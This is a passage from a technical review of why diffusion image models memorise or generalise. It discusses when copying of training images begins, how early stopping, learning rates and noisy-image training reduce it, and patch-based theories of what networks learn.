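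Verma and colleagues compared 500 memorised prompts with 2,000 others on Stable Diffusion v1.4. At a 1% false-alarm rate, their measure identified 53% of the memorised prompts without cycling and 87% after 60 cycles. It identified only 19% when they did not subtract the value for an empty prompt. Wen and colleagues' detector, which needs no cycling, identified 84% of the same prompts and was better overall at ranking memorised prompts above others. The cycling method did better when the ordinary prompts came from the model's own training captions, identifying 82% against 74%.

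When copying is rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate can make many of the flagged prompts false alarms. Among real users' images, 1.2% were close matches. If the same share of prompts led to copies, about half of the prompts that the cycling method flagged would be false alarms.

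## Does stopping training early prevent copying?

A network that eventually copies its training images usually generates new ones for a long time first. Stopping training during that period prevents copying, at least as measured by the one-third rule, and the period grows in proportion to the size of the training set. However, stopping early has drawbacks, and it protects some training images less than others.

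### When copying starts

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained U-Nets on sets of 128 to 32,768 CelebA portraits, converted to greyscale and reduced to 32×32 pixels, so $d$ is 1,024. Their standard network had 4 million parameters, and each optimisation step used 512 portraits, or the whole set if it was smaller. Throughout training they generated batches of 10,000 images, computed the FID against held-out portraits and counted copies with the one-third rule.

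The FID fell quickly and reached its minimum after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies appeared after about $300n$ steps. For four of the training sets, this rule gives:

| Training portraits | Good images after | Copies after about |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100,000 steps | 38,000 steps |
| 1,024 | 100,000 steps | 310,000 steps |
| 8,192 | 100,000 steps | 2.5 million steps |
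| 32,768 | 100,000 steps | 9.8 million steps |

With about 330 training portraits, the model starts copying just as its images become good. With fewer, it starts copying before its images are good, so no stopping point gives images that are both good and new.

At $t = 0.01$, the losses on training and held-out portraits were almost equal at first, then the training loss kept falling while the held-out loss rose. They diverged after a training time that was also proportional to $n$, and always some way before the first copies appeared. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss therefore ended training before copying began. With 32,768 portraits, the two losses were still close after 11 million steps. This is probably partly because a network of fixed size can't represent the empirical score of a large enough training set, however long it trains.

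With a fixed batch size, the linear law could arise simply because each portrait is used less often when the training set is larger. Training for $300n$ steps with 512 portraits per step always uses each one about 150,000 times. Bonnaire and colleagues ruled this out by using the whole training set at every step. Each step then used every portrait once, whatever the size of the set, and copying still started later with larger sets.

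They also varied the width of the network, from 1 million parameters to 16 million. Doubling the width halved both times, so the training-set size at which they coincide stayed about the same.

### Why the spikes come last

At low noise, the empirical score is a smooth part, close to the true score, plus a sharp pull towards each training example in a small region around it. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions before sharp ones. Bonnaire and colleagues suggest that this creates the gap between the two times, and they work out a simple case exactly.

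Their model is a random-feature network, $s(x) = A\,\phi(Fx/\sqrt d)/\sqrt p$. The matrix $F$ holds random weights that never change, $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and training adjusts only the matrix $A$. The data are Gaussian. Since the network is linear in $A$, gradient descent reduces the error separately along a set of fixed directions. Along each direction the error decays exponentially, with a characteristic time of

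$$\tau_\lambda = \frac{p/d}{\sigma(t)^2\,\lambda},$$

where $p$ is the number of features and $\lambda$ is the corresponding eigenvalue of the features' correlation matrix. Suppose that $p$ is much larger than $n$, and $n$ much larger than $d$. The theory then gives the following:

- About $d$ eigenvalues are of order $p/d$. Their directions take a time that does not depend on $n$. For Gaussian data the true score is linear, and these directions are enough to learn it.
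- About $n$ eigenvalues are close to $v^2p/n$. The constant $v^2$ measures how much the features of two noisy versions of the same example have in common, beyond what a linear function would give them. These directions take a time of about $n/(d\,\sigma(t)^2v^2)$, and the network overfits through them.
- The remaining directions affect neither the training loss nor the test loss.

The number of slow directions equals the number of training examples, $n$, and the time they take is proportional to $n$. In simulations with 100 dimensions, 6,400 features and 400 to 3,200 training examples, the training and test losses separated at the predicted times.

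Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, give an argument that needs neither Gaussian data nor random features. They study kernel regression, which describes very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. Each bump in the noised training set carries $1/n$ of the probability, so only one training input in $n$ falls near any given example. The part of the training signal that shapes the score there is $1/n$ as strong as the part that shapes it everywhere. This gives a lower bound on the time needed to learn the pull towards single examples:

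$$\tau_{\text{copy}} \gtrsim \frac{n}{\sigma^{\nu}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise scale, and $\nu$ depends on how smooth the kernel is. Halving the noise scale doubles the time for standard ReLU networks in this regime, where $\nu = 1$, and quadruples it for random features, where $\nu = 2$. Simulations of networks with one hidden layer followed the bound closely, even when the weights moved far from their starting values.

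The argument requires the noise scale to be much smaller than the distance between training examples. In high dimensions, this holds even when the noise is quite strong. The two small colour images in the earlier example are 27.7 apart, so noise of scale 2 still meets the requirement. The bound also implies that a network learns the pull towards training examples at strong noise before it does at weak noise. This fits Dodson and colleagues' finding that single denoising steps gave more copies at intermediate noise than at the lowest noise.

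### The same law for larger networks and for text

Favero and colleagues trained networks with about 500 million parameters on four subsets of CIFAR-10, from 2,048 to 16,384 images. Copying again started at a time roughly proportional to the size of the training set. After 262,144 steps, the share of copies ranged from 1% for the largest subset to 100% for the smaller ones. When they stopped training on 16,384 images just as the two losses separated, none of the network's outputs were copies and the FID was 5.4. The FID rose once copying began, even though its reference set included the training images.

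The same result held for language models. The researchers trained a masked diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden characters instead of removing Gaussian noise, on 64 to 1,024 passages of Wikipedia text. They measured copying by the share of characters that matched the closest training passage. The time at which copying started grew linearly with the number of passages. It also grew linearly with the amount of data when they continued training Stable Diffusion on subsets of its original training data. Switching to Adam, the optimiser that most practitioners use, changed the starting time by a constant factor but kept the growth linear.

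Marion and Wu confirmed the law on CIFAR-10 subsets of the same sizes, with networks of 3 million to 201 million parameters. Larger networks started copying sooner but produced better images before that point.

The studies differ on how batch size affects when copying starts. Marion and Wu varied it from 16 to 128 images and found that the number of training steps before copying started was inversely proportional to batch size, so the start depended on how often the network had seen each image. Favero and colleagues found that the starting time hardly changed between small batches and the full training set, and concluded that the number of steps matters. The full-batch experiments of Bonnaire and colleagues support this conclusion, because their networks saw every image at every step but did not all start copying at the same time. The difference may come from the optimiser, since Marion and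 Wu used Adam and Bonnaire and colleagues did not, or from the range of batch sizes. This disagreement affects how to extrapolate the law to models trained with batches of thousands of images.

### New but wrong

Stopping training early can more easily ensure that a model's outputs are new than that they are correct. Favero and colleagues tested this with an artificial language, in which they could check every output against the rules. A random grammar builds each string by replacing one symbol with two, then each of those with two more, for a fixed number of levels. With three levels, a network needs about 4,096 training strings to learn all the rules. When the researchers used fewer, the share of valid outputs rose only when the network started copying. With 4,096 or 16,384 strings, the network's error rate fell below 15% before it copied anything.

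When trained on 1,024 strings from a five-level grammar, about a tenth of what the full grammar requires, the network learned the rules for short stretches of text. Errors in the deepest rules fell only once it began to copy training strings. A network stopped before that point writes new strings that are locally correct but wrong as a whole. The portraits from small training sets had similar faults. So a good stopping time can't make up for having too little data to learn the structure.

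Marion and Wu found that quality can also vary unexpectedly before copying starts. The distance between generated and real images fell, rose, and fell again, whereas they had predicted that it would fall until copying set in and then rise. In the middle phase, the network had a low training loss but generated images that were far from the real ones as a batch. The FID curves of Bonnaire and colleagues show a similar rise for 1,024 portraits, although their paper does not comment on it. This may be because the network learns different noise levels at different speeds, but Marion and Wu found no clear pattern when they split the loss by noise level. They saw no such rise in similar experiments on ImageNet. Stopping training at an arbitrary point before copying may therefore produce worse images than stopping earlier or later.

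The triangle inequality explains why Marion and Wu found nearly equal distances to training and held-out images even after copying began. If the two reference sets are close to each other as batches, any third batch is almost equally far from both, even if it consists of copies. Someone who chooses the stopping time by FID therefore can't detect copying by comparing the training and held-out scores.

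### A preference for training data before the loss turns

The held-out loss seems to be a better guide, since it starts to rise before the first copies appear. But in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) show that stopping at its minimum is too late to rule out a milder effect. They trained 15 networks on separate sets of 1,024 greyscale portraits, generated images from the same starting noise with each, and measured how similar the images were. If the networks had learned only what portraits have in common, their outputs should agree.

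The outputs of networks trained on different sets became more similar early in training, then drifted apart while the held-out loss was still falling. At the lowest held-out loss, the networks produced visibly different faces, some of which shared features with the nearest portrait in their own training set. The one-third rule flagged fewer than one output in a thousand on average at every checkpoint. At first, the denoising functions of two networks agreed equally well on noisy versions of training portraits and of new ones, but once the outputs began to drift apart, the agreement depended on whether one of the networks had trained on the portrait.

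Test loss can fall while a model grows more dependent on its training set. The average of twenty measurements, for example, lies closer to those measurements than to twenty fresh ones, but it is still a better estimate than a guess made without data. Garnier-Brun and colleagues found the same thing in synthetic data with a known hierarchy of features. Networks first learned the coarse features, which look the same in any sample, and then finer ones, which they had to estimate from their particular training examples. These estimates improved the loss on average. A score built by formula, without a network or an optimiser, was also biased towards its training data at the setting with the lowest test loss, so the effect does not come from the way networks learn.

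Favero and colleagues similarly compared two networks, each trained on 2,048 portraits, and reported nearly identical images until copying began. The larger training sets may explain part of the difference. Garnier-Brun and colleagues also averaged over many pairs of networks, which makes a small drift easier to see. For a hospital that trains a model on patients' scans, their result is a reason to stop training well before the held-out loss reaches its minimum and to accept somewhat worse images. The result is also relevant to Imagen, which reproduced some training images when Nicholas Carlini, Milad Nasr and colleagues attacked it, even though its developers had reported no overfitting.

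### Overfitting the loss without copying

A network can also fit its training loss almost perfectly without copying any training data. Hugo Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove this for a kernel model in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*. They assume that $n$ and $d$ are of similar size and train a separate model at each noise level, starting from zero and using gradient descent with very small steps. Training passes through three phases. The table gives the per-coordinate error in the predicted noise on fresh data, for data with unit variance at $t = 0.2$. A model that always predicts zero has an error of 1, and the best possible predictor for Gaussian data has an error of 0.67.

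| Phase | Training time | Prediction on fresh data | Training loss | Error on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalising | of order $d$ | linear, from the covariance of the training set | falling | lowest, between 0.67 and 1 |
| Overfitting | a higher power of $d$ | treats the whole input as noise | near zero | 2.03 |
| Copying | longer than any power of $d$ | points to the nearest training example | near zero | 4.07 |

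The last two errors can be derived directly. A model that treats the whole input $e^{-t}x_0 + \sigma(t)z$ as noise is wrong by the clean part, whose squared size is $e^{-2t}/\sigma(t)^2$ after division by $\sigma(t)$. A model that subtracts the wrong training example makes the same error, plus an equally large one from the example it subtracted. These two errors are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so the squared error doubles.

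In the overfitting phase, the model consists of a linear function plus a narrow correction around each training example. The corrections bring the training loss to almost zero. In high dimensions, the sampler's path stays almost perpendicular to every training example, so it does not pass through the corrected regions and the output has a Gaussian distribution. The proof covers training times up to slightly beyond $d$, which includes the start of the overfitting phase, and Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues expect the result to hold for longer training times.

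New samples from this phase may still be poor, because the model gradually loses the covariance it learned in the first phase. If it treated the whole input as noise at every noise level, its score would match that of data concentrated at a single point, and the sampler would return the mean of the data plus some leftover noise. Even at its best, this model generates only Gaussian data, and photographs don't follow a Gaussian distribution.

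In the kernel model, overfitting also starts after a time proportional to $n$, as in the U-Nets, but copying takes longer than any power of $d$, whereas the U-Nets began to copy soon after they began to overfit. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues attribute the model's limits to weights that barely change during training and to the lack of structure such as convolutions. The separation between overfitting and copying may still exist in other models, since Kaiser and Kollmann measured overfitting in large image models that rarely copy.

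Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026) prove in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* that a model can't both overfit and learn a score that generalises well unless the number of training examples grows exponentially with the dimension. They name stopping training early as one of two safeguards. The other is that the score a network learns changes smoothly with diffusion time, which makes it hard to fit the abrupt changes of the empirical score at low noise.

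### Is the question settled?

Marion and Wu consider the question of why large models don't memorise largely resolved, because with large training sets, copying starts only after any reasonable training budget has run out. They think researchers should now study what a network learns before it starts to copy. However, *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) calls it "unresolved" whether diffusion models truly generalise.

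The numbers mostly support Marion and Wu. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) estimates that standard training shows each image to the network about 2,000 times, both for DDPM on CIFAR-10 and for EDM on ImageNet at 64×64 pixels. The U-Nets trained on portraits needed about 150,000 views per image before they copied.

However, the margin depends on the set-up. The 500-million-parameter networks of Favero and colleagues had all started copying by 262,144 steps, which for the largest subset is 16 steps per training image, not 300. At that rate, a network trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images would start copying within 800,000 steps. The original DDPM trained on this dataset for about that long, with a network less than a tenth of the size. So on small public datasets, the protection comes partly from using a small network. For datasets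 of hundreds of millions of images, the margin is much larger.

The law also describes typical images, while most known cases of copying in large models involve atypical ones. An image that appears $k$ times in the training set carries $k/n$ of the probability instead of $1/n$, so by Favero and colleagues' argument the network should learn its spike about $k$ times sooner. An image repeated 100 times among a million others would be at risk as early as a single image in a set of 10,000. This agrees with the finding that attacks on Stable Diffusion work best on repeated images. Isolated images are also at greater risk, since networks copied them first in Merger and Goldt's experiments. Stopping before the average share of copies starts to rise may therefore not protect an unusual image.

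Captions and labels further weaken the protection that early stopping gives. Giving every image its own label was enough to make a network copy its training data even when it trained on all of CIFAR-10. Many people also adapt a large model to a few hundred pictures or fewer, which leaves little or no training time between the point where the model makes good images and the point where it starts copying.

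A test of 10,000 outputs can also miss a copying rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean hundreds of copies a day for a service that generates millions of images daily. The linear law explains why copying is rare in large models but doesn't rule it out, and there is direct evidence that these models copy training images that are repeated, isolated or individually captioned.

### Larger learning rates

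Like early stopping, the learning rate can keep a network away from the exact optimum, because gradient descent can't settle into a minimum that is too sharp for its step size. If the loss around a minimum has curvature $\lambda$ in some direction, each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum in that direction by $1 - \eta\lambda$. With a curvature of 30 and a learning rate of 0.1, that factor is $-2$, so each step leaves the weights twice as far away on the other side. A minimum is stable only if its curvature is below $2/\eta$ in every direction.

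The empirical score changes abruptly between training examples, and a network that reproduces it is at a sharp minimum of the training loss. In *Taking a Big Step* (2025), Yu-Han Wu and colleagues prove that a large enough learning rate therefore prevents the network from fitting the empirical score closely at low noise, however long it trains. The proof covers two-layer networks and one-dimensional data. They describe the result as the first demonstration that the learning rate alone can prevent full memorisation.

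Marion and Wu's experiments on CIFAR-10 support this only in part. They tried learning rates from $10^{-5}$ to $4 \times 10^{-4}$, above which training diverged. If a larger rate only sped up training, copying would start 40 times sooner at the highest rate than at the lowest. The actual factor was smaller, so large rates slow down copying relative to the rest of training, and they gave better images before copying began. But both effects appeared during training, whereas the theory describes only where training can end. Smaller batches also improved the best images but did not change how fast the share of copies grew once copying had started.

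### Fewer noise draws

In the experiments in *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features*, models copied less when each example had fewer noise draws $m$. For the random-feature model, the theory predicted a peak in test loss at $m = 1$, where the number of features matches the number of examples, and no peak when $m$ is infinite. Urfin and colleagues solved the cases between $m = 1$ and infinite $m$ and tested them on U-Nets with 29,000 to 240 million parameters, using 512 to 8,192 portraits and a fixed set of noise draws.

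In ordinary regression, the test error peaks when the model is just large enough to fit every data point, then falls again as the model grows. This is called double descent, and the second fall is the benign overfitting described earlier. The diffusion models showed a peak too. With $n$ training examples and $m$ noise draws per example, the peak in the theory occurs at about $nm$ features, because the model has to fit $nm$ pairs of example and noise. But the test loss starts to rise at about $n$ features, whatever $m$ is. For 50,000 examples and 2,000 draws, the test loss therefore gets worse as the model grows from 50,000 to 100 million features.

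Past the peak, the test loss falls but stays above its earlier minimum, and the gap is larger at lower noise. As usual, very large models fit the training pairs smoothly, and the fit carries over to fresh noise. But this is fresh noise on the same $n$ examples, so the model approaches the empirical score. The learned score depends only weakly on the noise drawn for the training set and is consistently far from the true score.

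With early stopping, the largest U-Nets reached a lower test loss and a better FID than networks of any size trained to the end, and in the random-feature theory a penalty on large weights had the same effect. This agrees with Marion and Wu's finding that larger networks produced better images before copying started. Reducing $m$ is a less attractive remedy because a small, fixed set of noise draws makes copying harder but also makes the network fit the random details of those draws, which produces the peak.

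### Training on noisy images

Another approach withholds the clean images at high noise. In *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026) train as usual below a chosen noise scale $\sigma_c$. Above it, they train on only one noisy copy of each image, made with noise of scale $\sigma_c$ before training starts and kept fixed throughout.

The network can still learn to predict clean images from these. Leaving out the shrinkage, suppose $x_c$ is the stored noisy image and $x$ is the same image with further noise, at a total scale of $\sigma$. Then

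$$\mathbb{E}[x_c \mid x] = \left(1 - \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma^2}\right)\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x] + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma^2}\,x.$$

Ambient diffusion replaces $\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x]$ on the right-hand side with the network's output, then trains the network so that this side matches the stored image $x_c$ as closely as possible. With a threshold of 1 and a current noise scale of 2, the right-hand side is three quarters of the network's output plus a quarter of its input. With unlimited data, this training gives the same denoiser as ordinary training.

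Shah and colleagues base their choice of threshold on an argument by Vitaly Feldman about classifiers. Real datasets contain many rare kinds of object, each represented by a single example. A classifier can't distinguish an outlier from an example that represents a small group, and memorising the second kind improves accuracy on the whole group. Some memorisation is therefore necessary for the best accuracy. Strong noise makes rare groups indistinguishable from common ones, so the argument no longer applies. Shah and colleagues conclude that a diffusion model needs to memorise only at low noise, where it fills in fine detail.

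In a test with 300 faces from FFHQ, thresholds between 0.4 and 4 gave different trade-offs between FID and copying. At least one of them did better than standard training on one measure without doing worse on the other. Thresholds outside this range gave the same results as standard training. The useful range overlaps with the noise scales where Dodson and colleagues located the cause of copying. For Stable Diffusion 2, combining the threshold method with one by Wen and colleagues produced new images for prompts that had previously returned training pictures.

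They also show that the exact optimum of their training problem reveals less about an image. Suppose the training set is a single picture and an attacker collects 100 samples at the threshold noise scale. A standard model adds fresh noise to the picture in each sample, so averaging them cuts the noise to a tenth. The ambient model produces the same noisy picture all 100 times, so averaging removes none of the noise.

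This protection applies only above the noise threshold. If both parts of the network reached their optimum, the high-noise part would produce a stored noisy image, and the low-noise part would then remove the noise and return the original. As calculated earlier for small colour images, at a noise scale of 2 one training image already has practically all the weight, so the low-noise part would almost always recover the right one. The method therefore works only because networks fall short of the optimum. Shah and colleagues offer a plausible reason: random noise can't be compressed, so it takes far more capacity to store than a clean picture. They only conjecture that combining a high-noise part that has not memorised with a low-noise part that has will produce new images.

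## What do networks learn instead of the kernel density estimate?

Until a trained network starts to copy its training images, the function it computes differs from the empirical score. With enough training images, this function hardly depends on which ones were used.

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of U-Nets on CelebA portraits, 80 pixels square. They removed duplicate portraits and gave the two networks in each pair separate training sets, then generated images from both networks using the same starting noise. With 1 to 100 portraits each, the networks reproduced their own training images. With 1,000, they produced distorted versions of them. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces, which did not resemble any portrait in either training set.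 The results were similar for bedroom photographs and for a smaller network without a U-Net's structure.

Two samplers that used the exact empirical scores could not agree like this, because each would return a portrait from its own training set. But the agreement doesn't show that the learned function is correct, since two networks of the same design can make the same mistake. Kadkhodaie and colleagues therefore define generalisation as independence from the training set and treat image quality as separate evidence.

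The networks were trained on each portrait 1,000 times, far less often than the U-Nets in the previous section needed before they copied training images. The result therefore describes what networks learn early on, and longer training might have made the pair diverge.

### Waves that follow the outlines of a picture

To see what the networks computed, Kadkhodaie and colleagues measured how the denoised image changes when the noisy input changes slightly. These derivatives form a $d \times d$ matrix, the Jacobian. The networks had no additive constants, so their output is the Jacobian multiplied by the input. If the Jacobian is symmetric, which is approximately true here, the output can be written as

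$$D(x) = \sum_k \lambda_k(x)\,\langle x, e_k(x)\rangle\,e_k(x).$$

The network in effect splits the noisy image into patterns $e_k$, multiplies each by a factor $\lambda_k$ and adds the results. A factor near 1 keeps a pattern, while a factor near 0 removes it.

The Jacobian of the best possible denoiser is the covariance of the clean image given the noisy one, divided by $\sigma^2$. The same formula holds for the ideal denoiser for a training set, which at low noise puts all its weight on one example. The covariance is then zero, and the denoiser keeps no pattern from the input. The trained network instead kept the patterns that carried the input's content.

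On a noisy portrait, these patterns were waves that ran along outlines and across smooth regions, and those with smaller factors had higher frequencies. A picture of a dark hill against a bright sky would have slow waves within the sky, others within the hill, and some along the ridge that change sharply across it. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call this a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis.

They trained on synthetic pictures for which they knew the best patterns, to find out whether the waves come from the network or from the photographs. On smooth regions separated by smooth outlines, where such waves are close to optimal, the network's error fell with the noise at nearly the best possible rate. Five patterns are enough to denoise pictures of a disk that varies only in position, size and two brightness levels. The network found these five but also kept unnecessary waves along the disk's edge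 and in the background, so it removed too little noise. When they scrambled the pixels of every portrait in the same way, the network denoised the scrambled portraits much worse than ordinary ones.

### An ideal denoiser that sees only patches

Kamb and Ganguli derive an explicit formula for networks built only from convolutions. A convolution combines each pixel with its near neighbours, using the same weights everywhere in the image. In a network with few convolution layers, each output pixel therefore depends only on a patch of the input around it (locality), and shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount (translation equivariance).

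They minimise the usual training loss over all functions with these two properties. The derivation resembles the one for the ideal denoiser. The output at a pixel $q$ can depend only on the contents of the patch around it, written $x_{\Omega(q)}$, so one can find the best value separately for every possible patch. That value is again a weighted mean:

$$\hat D_q(x,t) = \sum_{p} w_p\,c(p), \qquad w_p \propto \exp\!\left(-\|x_{\Omega(q)} - e^{-t}p\|^2/2\sigma(t)^2\right).$$

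The sum runs over every patch $p$ of the right size, at every position in every training image, and $c(p)$ is the patch's central pixel.

A model constrained only to be equivariant produces only shifted copies of whole training images. If the only constraint is locality, the model mixes patches from different images, but each patch has to stay in its original position. With both constraints, any patch can appear anywhere. Real networks usually surround an image with zeros, which show how close a patch is to the border, so Kamb and Ganguli also derive a version that compares border patches only with border patches.

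The theory does not predict the patch size, so Kamb and Ganguli take it from trained networks. The patch shrinks as the noise falls, from a large part of the image to less than about 5 pixels across late in sampling.

### Copying one patch at a time

If the sampler runs to zero noise and its path converges, every pixel of the generated image has exactly the value of a pixel in the training set. Kamb and Ganguli prove that this training pixel is the centre of the training patch closest to the patch around the generated pixel. They call such an image a locally consistent patch mosaic.

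Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3×3 pixels. Every pixel of a generated image is then black or white, and its colour must match the majority of the patch around it. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide satisfy this rule. An image 32 pixels wide can be divided into 16 two-pixel columns, and colouring each column black or white already gives 65,536 different images.

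The formula still copies, but separately at each pixel. It is the ideal denoiser with training patches in place of training images, so each pixel has its own kernel density estimate. CIFAR-10 contains about 51 million patches of 5×5 pixels, counting one per pixel in each image, and a colour patch has only 75 numbers. If we treat the patches as independent and their pixel values as uncorrelated with unit variance, the collapse-time formula gives 0.49, compared with 2.48 for whole images. The 0.49 is only a rough figure because patches overlap and neighbouring pixels are correlated. New images arise because distant pixels can end up with patches from different training images.

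### How well the mosaics match real networks

Kamb and Ganguli compared the formula's output with that of trained networks started from the same noise. They measured agreement by $r^2$, which is 1 for a perfect prediction of the pixel values and 0 for one no better than their average. For small convolutional networks called ResNets, the median was 0.94 on handwritten digits, 0.90 on both clothing pictures and CIFAR-10, and 0.96 on CelebA portraits. For U-Nets without attention, it was between 0.89 and 0.93. The paper's abstract gives slightly higher values for the best model on each dataset. The formula predicts individual images, which tests the theory far more strictly than comparing averages would.

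The formula also reproduced typical mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in sampling, each pixel depends only on its immediate surroundings, so two distant parts of a picture can independently turn into legs.

For portraits, the U-Net made better-structured faces than the ResNet, and the version of the formula that keeps patches in their original positions predicted the U-Net's faces better than the equivariant version did. Each output pixel of the ResNet can depend on at most 17×17 pixels of a 32×32 image, while the U-Net can use the whole image to determine each pixel's position.

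Most practical image models also contain attention layers, which can combine information from any two parts of an image. For a U-Net with attention trained on CIFAR-10, the median $r^2$ fell to 0.77 over 100 images. The exact copying solution still reached 0.48 on the same images, probably because the coarse layout of a picture is settled at high noise, where all these denoisers behave similarly. In many cases the network seemed to turn the formula's mosaic into a recognisable object by separating the object from the background. Kamb and Ganguli leave a theory of attention to future work.

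### Does locality come from the network or the data?

Transformers also generate new images, even though they have no built-in locality. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) argues from this that networks learn to be local because of how pixels in photographs are correlated.

Their argument starts from the Wiener filter, the best denoiser among linear functions. For centred data and without shrinkage, it is

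$$W = U\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{v_k}{v_k+\sigma^2}\right)U^{\mathsf T},$$

where the columns of $U$ are the data's principal components, the independent directions of variation, and $v_k$ is the variance in each. The filter keeps directions in which the data vary more than the noise and suppresses the others.

Suppose two neighbouring pixels have unit variance and a correlation of 0.9. At noise scale 1, the optimal linear filter estimates the first pixel as 0.37 times its own noisy value plus 0.28 times its neighbour's. At noise scale 0.1, the two weights are 0.95 and 0.04. The filter becomes local at low noise, even though it can use any pixel, because a pixel's own noisy value is then a much better guide to its true value than its neighbour's is.

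Lukoianov and colleagues measured which input pixels affected a given output pixel in a U-Net and in a transformer, both trained on CIFAR-10. The patterns were similar in the two networks and resembled those of the Wiener filter. On CelebA-HQ, a set of centred portraits, the patterns depended on the pixel's position and followed the structure of the face.

They also added a faint "W" in a single random colour to every CIFAR-10 image, which correlated all the letter's pixels, including distant ones. A U-Net trained on these images learned to use the whole W when denoising a pixel inside it, as long as the noise was weak compared with the added signal. So convolutions do not force this network to be local when distant pixels help it denoise.

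Lukoianov and colleagues then replaced the square patches in the formula of Kamb and Ganguli with the sets of pixels that the Wiener filter uses most, which removes the need to measure patch sizes in a trained network. For comparison they included the patches of Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, who also combine local denoisers but take the shapes of the patches from a trained U-Net. The table gives the average $r^2$ against a U-Net without attention, over 128 images:

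| Prediction | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal denoiser for the training set | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Wiener filter alone | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Square patches | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Patches shaped by a trained U-Net | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Patches shaped by the Wiener filter | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second U-Net with different starting weights | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

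The square patches score much lower here than in Kamb and Ganguli's own tests, where the median for U-Nets on CIFAR-10 was 0.90. The studies used different networks, and Kamb and Ganguli report medians rather than averages. A few very poor predictions affect medians less, but it's unclear how much of the gap these differences explain. Even the best formula falls well short of the second U-Net on CIFAR-10 and on digits, so these theories still miss a large part of what networks reliably learn. The formula is also still a weighted mean of training pixels, so it is another way of copying piece by piece.

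The evidence is mixed on whether locality comes from the data or the architecture. The planted W and the similarity between U-Nets and transformers favour the data, while the scrambled portraits of Kadkhodaie and colleagues and the unnecessary waves around the disks favour the architecture. Rearranging pixels does not change the lowest possible denoising error, either among linear functions or among all functions, so the U-Net's worse performance on the scrambled portraits must come from its design or training.

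Pixel correlations alone also can't explain why networks don't copy, because the ideal denoiser uses all the training data and does copy. Something must make networks learn the correlations before the individual images, and the previous section's results on training time offer one reason. Lukoianov and colleagues also credit the architecture, writing in their revised abstract that its main role is to capture locality patterns already in the data.

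### Where networks depart from the empirical score

In all these accounts, the network fails to fit the empirical score. Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* that this failure occurs mainly at inputs that training never covers. They estimated how much the thin shells formed by noisy versions of different ImageNet images overlap, using the compressed codes that many image models work on. The overlap was essentially zero up to time 0.8, where time 0 is clean data and time 1 is pure noise.

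They then measured how far the sampling paths of SiT-XL, a large transformer trained on ImageNet, were from the nearest shell. The paths left the shells within a few steps, after which the network has to extrapolate from what it learned inside them.

In a comparison of four sizes of SiT, the larger networks' learned scores were closer to the empirical score inside the shells but further from it along sampling paths outside them. The same pattern appeared with Gaussian data, for which the true score is linear and a network could in principle have learned one simple function for the whole space.

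This idea explains why guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the scores with and without a label, has a clear effect. At a noisy training image, the two empirical scores are almost the same for most of the process, because the original image already has nearly all the weight in both. A sampler that followed them exactly would stay at noisy training images, and guidance would do almost nothing. In real sampling, the two learned scores differ clearly. Song and colleagues attribute this to extrapolation. The network learned the labelled score only around images with that label and the unlabelled score around all images, so the two extrapolate differently to the space between training images.

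In another test, SiT-XL denoised a training image with added noise and returned the original image up to time 0.8. At low noise this is weak evidence of memorisation, since any good denoiser would do the same with a new image. It is stronger evidence near time 0.8, where most of the detail is lost and a denoiser without knowledge of the image would have to invent it.

Song and colleagues' conclusion that networks do not underfit at all inside the shells is too strong as a general rule. A network that matched the empirical score there would denoise training images almost perfectly and new ones badly. The U-Nets that Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained on 100,000 portraits denoised training and new images equally well at every noise level. The trend with network size is better supported and fits the overfitting that Kaiser and Kollmann measured in large models.

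Bertrand and Massias describe a related experiment with flow matching, in which the sampler followed the exact optimum up to a chosen time and a trained network afterwards. They conclude that it is critical for the network not to fit the optimum at the earliest, noisiest times. A possible reason, given the shells, is that the exact optimum ties a path to one training image almost immediately, so the network then receives the kind of input from which it has learned to recover that image.

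Song and colleagues also report that networks generalise worse when training covers a larger region. This agrees with experiments by Dodson and colleagues, who reduced copying by leaving out the noise levels at which the shells reach new images.

### The cost of representing the empirical score

Copying the training data lowers the training loss but may require a larger network, and *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* studies both effects. For data from several well-separated clusters, the paper proves that at low noise the true score has a higher training loss than the empirical score, by at least order $d/\sigma(t)^2$, unless the number of examples is exponential in $d$. For standard Gaussian data with 3,072 dimensions, the difference at $t = 0.01$ is about 152,000. Training therefore pushes the network strongly away from the true score, if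 the network can represent a function with lower loss.

The empirical score is hard for a network to represent because it changes abruptly. For the earlier training points at 0 and 4, its slope at the midpoint is 60 at noise scale 0.5. At the same noise, the score of a Gaussian with standard deviation 2 has a slope of only 0.24 in magnitude. The paper proves that the maximum steepness of the empirical score grows like $1/\sigma(t)^4$ as the noise falls, and suggests using weight decay to limit the steepness.

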